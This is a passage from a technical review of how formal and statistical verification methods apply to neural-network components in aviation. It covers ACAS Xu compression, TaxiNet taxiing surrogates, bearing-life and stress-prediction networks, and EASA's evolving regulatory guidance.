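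Pagetti (2023) gives the table's size as 4 gigabytes and MathWorks gives it as about 2, but both give about 3 megabytes for the networks that replace it. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine vertical separation times. Each has six layers of 50 neurons and 13,305 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter the whole set takes up 2.4 megabytes.

The networks reproduce the costs only approximately. If every cost is within d of the table's, a network is guaranteed to select the same advisory only where the table's lowest cost is more than 2d below the next lowest, because the network's value for the lowest may be too high and its value for the next too low. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is a problem at close range. Some costs jump from 0 to 15,000 at distances below 5,000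 feet, which is hard for a small network to reproduce, and the advisories' costs are nearly equal at very short distances.

Average accuracy can hide errors at close range. "Clear of conflict" is the right advisory in 95 percent of cases at ranges beyond 10,000 feet but only 15 percent at ranges below 5,000 feet. A network that always gave this advisory would do well at long range but fail when a collision was near.

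#### Checking each cell and keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues therefore compare the advisories directly:

1. Divide the input space into cells whose corners are neighbouring points in the table.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each cell.
3. Use a proof tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
4. Accept the cell if all of these are on the list. Otherwise, store that part of the table on the aircraft.

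In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a stored cell. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise it uses the network.

In 87 percent of the cells, all the corners have the same advisory, so if the cell passes, the network gives that advisory throughout. In the other cells, the network may give any advisory from the list at any point, so the proof shows only that its advisory matches some nearby entry.

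A fast tool based on linear bounds took about 15 minutes to check the cells. Exact tools needed another 48 to 63 hours for the cells it could not settle. Storing the failed cells took 974 kilobytes for an earlier set of networks, which at 24 bytes per cell is about 40,600 cells, or 13 percent of the total. For each of two designs that the researchers trained themselves, it took only about 4 kilobytes, or about 170 cells.

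The trial covered only 304,000 cells of the domain because it fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and the time to loss of vertical separation at zero. Damour and colleagues say that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof for every speed. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 billion cells. At the same rate, the exact tools would need more than 600 years on the same computer, though engineers could divide the work among many machines.

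Even complete agreement with the table would show only that the networks are about as safe as the table. Checking single advisories also does not show that a sequence of them keeps two aircraft apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion, working backwards from unsafe states, and found the networks unsafe. These networks had no table as a backup.

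### An image generator in place of a camera

A network that reads camera images has no table to serve as a reference, and no formula describes everything a camera might see. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, for example, uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway or taxiway and its heading angle. A controller steers the aircraft towards the line. Researchers have analysed several versions of this system using different surrogates.

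*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with the generator from a generative adversarial network. The generator learns to produce realistic images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of a dashed line is in view. Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

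The researchers then divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a proof tool calculated the range of steering angles over every image that the generator could produce. The researchers used these ranges and the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next. They marked all cells off the runway, then marked any cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeated this step until there were no more cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in any unmarked cell is certain to stay on the runway.

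This proved that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line unless it starts near an edge and points away from the centre. A second proof showed that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

#### The gap between generated and camera images

Both proofs cover only images that the generator can make. Katz and colleagues fitted it to 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. To keep the proof manageable, they trained a simpler network to imitate their first generator. They also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the ends of the original range often produced flawed images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*,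 point out that the network's input is also simplified, from colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey images of 8 × 16.

Katz and colleagues measured the gap by finding the generated image closest to each training image. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. A short distance does not by itself show that the proof holds for camera images, because a small change in an image may greatly change the steering. As with the pump, engineers would need a margin. They would have to show that every camera image lies within some distance r of an image generated for the same position, and prove the requirement for all images within r of a generated one. The measurement supports the first condition only for the training images, and the researchers leave adding disturbances to the generated images for later work.

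More faithful surrogates have since appeared. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train an image model whose extra inputs stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. On new taxiing images, a model with 50,000 parameters had an average error of 0.037, compared with 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' simplified generator, which has 232,000 parameters.

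They also studied a car that must brake before an obstacle. The table shows their results and those of Cai and colleagues for 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed. Similarity measures how well the surrogate preserves the structure of the images, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Surrogate and analysis | Similarity | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator, Cai and colleagues | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
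| Grey generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour image model, Akinwande and colleagues | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Many of the collisions are probably not due to the network. According to the benchmark's braking figures, a car starting in about 31 percent of the space would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the first moment.

The only analysis that settled every cell used the less faithful surrogate, so the share of cells settled is a poor measure of how much we can learn about the real car from a proof. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

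### Error probabilities in place of perception

Engineers can avoid modelling images by recording how often the network makes each mistake. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for a larger TaxiNet network with 24 layers. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified the heading correctly in 67.5 percent of the images, as being to one side in 30.4 percent, and as being to the other side in 2.1 percent.

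These percentages replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true position and heading, the controller reacts, and the aircraft moves. A program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The network's size doesn't affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

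Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activations match patterns associated with errors. The guard accepted 82.1 percent of the images. Accuracy on those was 76 percent instead of 70 for heading, and 66 percent instead of 62 for position. The guard lowered the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway.

#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the images are independent samples of what the camera will see and that conditions stay the same. The percentages are also estimates. For one heading, the network never reported the opposite heading in 2,101 images, but this error could still occur in about one of every 700. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited data, but left out errors that never occurred in the sample. They could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

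The model also draws the error at each step independently, but a real cause of error may persist across steps. If the network misreads a straight heading in the same way 30.4 percent of the time, the probability of three such errors in a row is 2.8 percent if they are independent. If they are caused by a shadow that stays in view, the probability could be close to 30.4 percent. The guard depends even more on the independence assumption. It takes a new picture after each rejection and gives up after ten rejections. If rejections were independent, it would give up about once in 30 million attempts, but if the same shadow is in all ten pictures, the guard may reject them all.

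Later work replaces each percentage with an interval. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) infers these intervals from data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) constructs interval models that are provably conservative and tests them on automatic braking with an object detector in a driving simulator. Intervals account for having too few images but not for images taken in the wrong conditions.

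#### Bright and dark images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much the conditions matter. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network identified the heading correctly in 91.3 percent of the bright images and 53.9 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps, assuming a probability of at least 90 percent that it starts on the line and heading straight.

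| Light in the first and second period | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It would be right only if the light changed at random from step to step in the same proportions as in the dataset.

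Watson and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure for journeys where nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, and any aircraft that gets through a period meets the starting conditions again, then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1 percent and 20 periods, this is about 18 percent. The bound holds for any order of the listed conditions, but an expert has to list them and supply images of each.

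### Tracing TaxiNet's failures to its training data

A surrogate for the camera leaves out any condition missing from the images used to build it. Katz and colleagues, for example, left other weather conditions and times of day for later work, so their proofs could not reveal a problem that arises only on sunny afternoons.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for such problems by running a version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The study, by Boeing and university researchers, used VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that generates test conditions and measures how close each run comes to breaking a requirement. The tests varied the time of day, cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so that the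 team would not know where to look for problems.

The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. In about 4,000 random runs, it succeeded 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 percent. The researchers then repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every repeated run succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

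Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Performance was also poor on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The researchers repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and this last problem disappeared.

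#### Results of retraining

The researchers then generated new training sets of the same size as the original and retrained the network with the same settings.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread mix of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

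The varied sets removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. They had the same number of images as the original set, so gaps in the original set's coverage probably caused the dependence, though Fremont and colleagues do not list the conditions it included. The crossing remained difficult until the researchers added more images of it. Even then, the aircraft typically strayed several metres from the line there, and performance on the rest of the runway fell.

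Adding only examples of a known failure can make a network worse. Fremont and colleagues took the network with an 82 percent success rate, added 20 percent more images and continued training. The success rate rose to 85 percent when the added images showed general conditions, but fell to 73 percent when they showed only the crossing. The researchers call the best network's 14 percent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing built TaxiNet only as a prototype. They also trained and tested the new networks in the same simulator, which is itself a surrogate for a real runway.

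## How well have these methods worked on industrial components?

Formal tools have proved useful properties of several networks that companies built for real products, sometimes within minutes. But the networks were small, and nearly all the proofs cover only limited changes to chosen test points. Most public evidence comes from three aviation projects: a study of the bearing-life estimator, an Airbus study of a network that predicts stresses in aircraft parts, and EASA's MLEAP project, which compared several kinds of methods.

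### A network that estimates bearing life

Collins Aerospace and EASA finished ForMuLA, their study of the bearing estimator, in April 2023. The estimator is a convolutional network that Collins trained and tested on records of bearings wearing out.

According to Cofer, the project team checked data quality with statistical methods, then used formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness (its behavior near the edge of the ODD) and monotonicity. The proofs therefore apply only to the network and do not show that the training set was sound.

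Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For example, if x and x′ are two time windows that differ only in an indicator of wear, the estimated remaining life should not be longer for the more worn bearing:

if x′ ≥ x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

This requirement compares two unknown inputs, which makes it hard to check for the whole ODD, so *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* again uses local requirements at the test points. If the network estimates 3,000 hours at a test point x, the requirement becomes f(x′) ≤ 3,000 for every x′ in a chosen range, which is an ordinary limit on one output.

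The local proofs thus rely on the statistical checks, because a test set without cold bearings leaves cold running unproved.

The team first used abstract interpretation to calculate a range that contains every possible output. If this range was too wide to show whether the network met a requirement, the team ran the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. A requirement can remain undecided after both steps, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the requirement holds.

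EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. Its summary omits the number of proofs and counterexamples and the computing times, but later tests of the same estimator provide some of these figures.

### The bearing networks in a public contest

Collins made three versions of the estimator public as a benchmark called Collins-RUL-CNN (RUL stands for "remaining useful life"). It includes the trained networks, the test data, sample requirements and a procedure for generating more requirements (Kirov and Rollini, *Benchmark*, 2024). The benchmark dates from 2022 and was still part of the neural network verification contest VNN-COMP in 2024 (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024) and again in 2026.

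The three networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 input values. Besides the stability and range problems described earlier, the set includes monotonicity problems with shifts of 5 to 20 percent. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 62 problems of 2026:

| Tool | Requirements proved | Counterexamples found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and nnenum (each) | 45 | 17 | 0 |
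| CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 44 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 62 |

The organisers do not know in advance which requirements hold, so the agreement between seven tools is reassuring. But the tools are not fully independent, because the team behind NNV also wrote its successor, n2v, and nnenum and Vibecheck share developers.

These proofs now take little computation. Each tool had six hours for the whole set, or just under six minutes per problem on average. One of the successful tools, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor. Another, n2v, is fully open source, and NeuralSAT's developers did not tune it for any benchmark. A company with a similar network could probably run similar checks on one rented computer.

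The 17 counterexamples do not mean that the estimator fails 27 percent of the time, because a program generated many of the requirements around random test points, with changes of up to 40 percent. Some of these requirements may be stricter than a maintenance workshop needs. The stability problems change at most 16 input values, which is 4 percent of the smallest network's input, so the proofs would not cover a fault in the power supply, which could disturb every reading in the window at once.

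So many tools solve the whole set that it can no longer show which is best. The contest's second track included six problems about a much larger Collins network, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. No tool scored higher than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark in that track. But the contest scores tools relative to the best one, and Ladner and colleagues had no description of this network's purpose or of the six requirements, so the result is weak evidence that the tools can now handle large industrial components.

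Tools are also starting to compare two runs of a network directly. The contest's new specification language can describe such comparisons, and the second track included 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks. But each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, compared with at least 400 for the bearing networks.

### Stress predictions at Airbus

Airlines usually maintain aircraft structures on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has undergone similarly severe stresses. Calculating the actual stresses on each aircraft would let airlines match maintenance to its history, but the simulations are too slow for routine use. Airbus therefore trained neural networks to replace the simulations. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) studies early prototypes of these surrogates.

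Each network takes 216 numbers describing the loads on the aircraft and predicts 81 stresses. It has two hidden layers of 165 neurons and about 77,000 parameters. The researchers trained five versions, with between 2 and 10,000 passes through the training data, and tested them at 1,000 points chosen to represent normal operation.

Airbus's structural experts helped to set the stability requirement. Every load may change by up to 5 percent of its value, all at the same time. The permitted change in each stress depends on the original prediction, in the network's normalised units:

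- If the prediction lies between −10 and 10, it may change by at most 1.
- Otherwise, it may change by at most 5 percent.

A test point counts as stable only if all 81 stresses stay within their limits. The rule is strictest just outside the central band. A prediction of 10 may change by 1, but a prediction of 11 by only 0.55, and the allowance returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. Most violations involved predictions above 10 or below −10.

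#### Attack, linear bounds and exact solver

Airbus engineers used to check stability by trying random inputs near each test point. This leaves most of the region unchecked. Even testing only the highest and lowest value of each load would take 2²¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁵, combinations. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced random sampling with three steps:

1. Attack the network. For each of the 81 outputs, a search follows the network's gradients towards inputs that push the prediction too high or too low. If any attack succeeds, the point is unstable.
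2. Calculate linear bounds with CROWN for the remaining points. If the bounds stay within the limits, the point is stable.
3. Give any undecided points to an exact mixed-integer solver, with a limit of 300 seconds each.

| | Network trained for 2 passes | Network trained for 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, shown by attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stable, proved by linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Stable, proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
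| Undecided | 0 | 0 |

Longer training did not make the network more stable. It also made the proofs harder, since linear bounds left 23 points undecided instead of 4.

The order of the steps had a large effect on the running time. The researchers measured these times on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor:

| Steps used | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver only | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |
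| Linear bounds, then exact solver | 267 seconds | 827 seconds |
| Attack, then exact solver | 20 seconds | 580 seconds |
| All three | 17 seconds | 320 seconds |

Attacks save time because a simple search quickly finds counterexamples that the exact solver is slow to find. For the first network, linear bounds added little because the exact tool calculates its own rough bounds before solving, and these settled all but four of the points. For the second network, linear bounds nearly halved the total time. The last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each.

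#### What the proofs added

The researchers ran the exact solver on all 1,000 points for both networks, and it found no unstable points that the attacks had missed. Engineers who only wanted a list of failures could therefore have stopped after about 11 seconds.

The formal steps proved that the remaining 558 and 552 points are stable under every combination of load changes within 5 percent, including combinations that a better attack might have found. The attacks alone would have shown only that one kind of search had failed at those points.

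Engineers also need the exact results to estimate how often an attack misses unstable points. If it finds all of 442 such points, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 0.7 percent of them on that network. This figure may not hold for later networks, because Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find as the networks become more stable.

The study covers 1,000 neighbourhoods but not the spaces between them. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot yet prove stability for the whole range of loads.

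#### Is the network at fault, or the requirement?

Part of the instability rate of about 45 percent may come from the requirement itself rather than from the surrogate. Suppose a stress equals the difference between two opposing loads, a − b, with a = 100 and b = 80. The stress is 20, so the requirement allows it to change by at most 1, or 5 percent. Raising a by 5 percent and lowering b by 5 percent gives 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9, so even a perfect surrogate would fail the requirement at this point.

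Opposing loads are common in structures, so engineers should run the original simulation at some of the counterexamples. If the simulated stress also changes by more than the limit, the requirement is too strict there; otherwise, the network is wrong. Ducoffe and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they suggest looking into looser limits.

#### Attempts to improve stability

Later work at Airbus tried to build stability into training. Ducoffe's slides *Robustness Verification* (November 2024) describe two approaches.

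Data augmentation adds altered inputs, including ones produced by attacks, to the training set. Each needs a label, which Ducoffe says can be either the label of the unaltered input or the network's own prediction, moved just far enough to meet the requirement. For example, if the limits are 95 and 105 and the network predicts 112 for the altered input, the new label under the second option is 105.

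Neither label is necessarily the correct stress. Because the network replaces a simulation, engineers could instead run that simulation on the altered loads and use its output as the label. This would take longer, but it would avoid teaching the network to ignore changes that affect the structure.

Certified training uses linear bounds at each training step to calculate the range of outputs that the permitted load changes could produce. It then penalises any part of that range outside the limits. Ducoffe tried this on five outputs that were especially easy to attack, training a separate network for each. The share of successful attacks fell by 5 to 10 percent compared with the earlier networks.

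This is a modest gain on part of the problem. According to the slides, about 40 percent of the outputs are problematic, which would be around 32 of the 81. A test point is unstable if even one output fails, so improving five outputs may leave the overall rate almost unchanged.

The slides and the paper both give about 45 percent as the share of test points that are unstable. But the slides also give a "stability accuracy" of about 40 percent for current models, while the paper's results imply about 55 percent. The lower figure may refer to newer networks or to a different measure. The paper's figure is better supported because the paper includes the counts for each step.

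### MLEAP's three aviation tasks

The MLEAP project, whose work on data quality came up earlier, also studied how to test trained networks. ForMuLA was one of its starting points. In May 2024, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final report*, set out what each of the project's aviation tasks had to achieve:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | No more than 10 percent of words wrong |
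| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | 95 percent accuracy |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables | A complete match with the tables |

Formal tools can directly check only the last of these requirements, because it applies to every entry. The other two are averages, so no single input can be a counterexample. One badly transcribed sentence, for instance, does not break a limit of 10 percent. To use a formal tool, engineers would have to write a different requirement, such as that a small change in lighting must not hide a dent the network has already found.

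Belkacem and colleagues compared formal methods with statistical tests on sampled data and with empirical methods such as field trials. The formal methods included exact solvers, abstract interpretation and reachability analysis, which follows a system's possible states over time. Some of their ratings were:

| What engineers want to know | Statistical methods | Formal methods | Empirical methods |
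|---|---|---|---|
| Is the training algorithm stable? | Suitable | Unsuitable, as the algorithm is probably too large | Unsuitable |
| Is the trained network stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Can the system reach an unsafe state? | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Does the method scale? | Yes, by sampling | Yes, but only locally | Only with human effort |

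These ratings are judgements made in advance, not measurements from the trials. The first row needs some qualification because abstract gradient training and similar methods can now certify small networks against limited faults in their training data.

The trials covered the aviation tasks and open-source examples from space, cars and healthcare. Belkacem and colleagues concluded that engineers can apply EASA's requirements for stability and robustness in practice, and that combining several methods works best. However, they could prove properties only around individual inputs, except in a few systems with a small enough number of inputs to allow some checks of the whole domain. Few of the available tools could handle large networks, and most were still academic software.

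Statistical theory had a similar limit in another part of the project, where researchers calculated bounds on how much worse a network might do on new data than on the data they already had. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Engineers therefore cannot expect a general statistical guarantee to fill every gap in the formal proofs.

### Trials on other components

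In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing used a formal verifier called Venus to analyse when two of Boeing's neural-network systems could operate safely and to find counterexamples where they could not.

A later study at Collins and Boeing shows a practical benefit more clearly. Cofer describes how the researchers used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Nobody had intended this behaviour, and the engineers could now look for its cause.

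The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) covers a harder kind of component, a system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with a runway. Its title indicates that the work aims at level A, the strictest level of design assurance in aviation, and that it is research on how to make the safety case.

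#### Outside aviation

Public trials outside aviation have also mostly involved small networks. In *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina used two networks to monitor an elevator's control system. One identifies the type of anomaly and the other estimates its size. The researchers also formally checked local robustness, which means that a small disturbance in the readings should not change the diagnosis.

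The 2026 contest included networks that predict good settings for an electricity grid from the demand on it. The tools had to prove that the predictions do not violate physical and operating limits by more than a tolerated amount. The benchmark's designers admit that the changes in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws, so a proof covers some situations that cannot occur, and a counterexample may be one of them.

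Another benchmark shows that engineers may have to change a component before they can verify it. Some databases use neural networks to predict where a record is stored. The original design has several networks in a tree, and the output of one determines which network runs next. Many tools could not handle this switching, so the designers trained a single larger network to do the same job. The larger network is a surrogate, so a proof about it applies to the original tree only if engineers can bound the difference between the two.

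### Small networks and interested testers

Parameter counts give a rough idea of the scale of the best-documented components:

| Network | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each of 45) | 5 | 13,305 |
| Airbus stress surrogate | 216 | About 77,000 |
| Collins bearing estimators | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 |

How many inputs may change, and by how much, can matter more than the size of the network. The Airbus network is smaller than most of the bearing networks, but its proofs allow all 216 loads to vary together, which is a broader test than changing 16 of a bearing network's inputs. Camera images are harder still, because a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million input values and a change of weather affects nearly all of them at once.

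Cofer expects progress to come first with components whose failure would have minor effects and with simple networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings, and expects networks that process images to remain difficult to approve for the most critical uses. The bearing and stress networks fit the early stages of this progression because their results go to maintenance planners, who have time to check a surprising prediction.

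Another weakness of most of the trials is that the people who ran them had an interest in the outcome. Collins supplied the bearing network and helped run ForMuLA, and Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the benefits. Airbus tested its own networks with its own software. Numalis, one of the three partners in MLEAP, sells software and services for assessing AI robustness, according to project slides published by EASA.

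This does not make the results wrong, and the Airbus team did report an unfavorable result, with nearly half of its test points failing. But developers know how to set up their own tools and choose which components and requirements to test, so an outside team might need more time or get fewer proofs.

The contest is a better check because the organisers run every tool under the same rules. However, six of the 2026 paper's nine authors also worked on competing tools. They have published the result files and scoring scripts, so others can check the totals. Airbus has also released its verification software, with examples such as a surrogate for braking distance. Outsiders can use these examples to test the method, but not to check the company's claims about its own stress networks.

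### Cost and practical benefit

Computing time is a small part of the cost of checking networks of this size. The Airbus checks took less than six minutes for 1,000 points, and the contest's time limit for the bearing problems was six hours. Some tools need commercial licences, but n2v's results show that free software can be enough.

The larger cost is probably the engineers' time. They have to decide how much a stress may change, choose representative test points, translate the requirement into a form the tool accepts and investigate each counterexample. Neither Ducoffe and colleagues nor EASA's summary of ForMuLA reports how many hours this took, so a company cannot use these trials to estimate what formal verification would add to a project's budget.

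The benefits are easier to see during design than afterwards. The Boeing study uncovered unintended behaviour, and the Airbus attacks showed which outputs needed attention. The Airbus researchers plan to save time by attacking the weakest outputs first when they test later versions. These findings can guide engineers even if no regulator asks for a proof.

None of the trials compares in-service failures of components developed with and without formal verification. Such a comparison would be difficult for rare failures. Suppose ordinary development leads to two failures per 100,000 flight hours and formal verification halves that rate. Researchers would need about 2.3 million flight hours for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. They would also have to make sure the groups did not differ in other ways, such as the age of the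 aircraft or the skill of the engineers.

Maintenance components would allow a quicker test. A company could develop two versions of a bearing estimator from the same data, using formal checks to improve only one, and run both in the background while the workshop follows its usual schedule. Each time a bearing wears out or the workshop removes and inspects one, the engineers could compare its condition with both predictions. They would get a measurement from every bearing instead of waiting for rare accidents.

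## What do aviation regulators and international standards accept as evidence?

Aviation regulators have not yet decided which methods provide sufficient evidence for a learned component. EASA has published objectives and suggested ways of meeting them, but, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* notes, there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. The company seeking approval (the applicant) therefore has to propose its own evidence and persuade the authority to accept it.

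### Laws, proposals and guidance

The binding rules come from EU law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 108 of the Act also amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law (EASA, 2026), so aviation rules on AI have to take the Act's requirements into account.

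EASA is drafting those rules in two steps. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned to publish it in 2026 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025) but had not done so by the time of Ryan's article.

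Adopting the first proposal would probably not make any one method compulsory. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to "acceptable means of compliance". In European aviation law, these describe one recognised way of meeting a rule, and applicants may propose another.

Until the new rules arrive, EASA's concept papers provide the most detailed guidance. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes its objectives as usable but not definitive, and following them does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can make guidance binding for a single product through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

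In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and advanced automation that may run with no person present.

Standards bodies are working on the same questions. The main documents are the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, ISO/IEC 24029-2 and ISO/IEC 42119-3.

| Document | Type | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
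| AI Act and Basic Regulation | Law | In force |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | Proposed rules | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary standard | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Published in 2023 |
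| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Voluntary technical specification | Revised draft, February 2026 |
| ForMuLA and MLEAP | Research | Finished in 2023 and 2024 |

### EASA's objectives for data

Under EASA's process, called learning assurance, the applicant plans and documents each step of development to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training. Issue 2 sets objectives for each step and often suggests "anticipated means of compliance".

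The applicant first writes requirements for the data, such as their accuracy, resolution and origin, then checks the datasets against them. To assess completeness, it can count the records in each cell of the operational design domain (ODD). EASA also suggests principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into two or three for plotting. Empty areas or dense clusters in the plot may indicate gaps, but a two-dimensional plot can look evenly filled when a combination of three factors is missing. EASA follows MLEAP's advice to combine several methods with expert judgement.

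Representativeness means that the records are independent samples from the right distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one of the suggested checks for simple quantities such as altitude. It compares the share of records below each value with the expected share and reports the largest difference. At its usual 5 percent level, the test detects only differences above about 14 percentage points with 100 records, but it detects differences of 0.6 points with 50,000. A dataset can therefore pass just because it has few records, or fail because it has so many that the test detects a difference with no practical effect. Applicants should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept. EASA asks them to set the requirements for the test before choosing it, so that they do not justify a result after the fact.

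For correctness, EASA lists sources of error, including sensors, sampling, cleaning and labelling, but names no method for finding them. An applicant could use a fitted surrogate to look for wrong labels, but would have to justify that choice itself. EASA also wants every operation on the data to be reproducible and traceable to the source. If engineers delete an outlier, a reviewer should be able to see which record they removed and why.

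### Stability and performance on new data

Under Issue 2, applicants should set acceptable levels for a model's stability and test it with disturbances representative of the ODD. Applicants who assume that sensor readings change by at most 5 percent therefore need sensor data to justify that limit. If a sensor can be off by 8 percent in the cold, a proof that only covers changes up to 5 percent is too narrow.

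Formal methods are one possible means of compliance. EASA states on its ForMuLA project page that the methods studied there can serve key objectives of Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, but this does not commit it to accepting any particular proof. If an applicant's proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of test points, the applicant still has to justify the rest of the operational design domain (ODD) by other means.

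Another objective calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. Issue 2 gives this example:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

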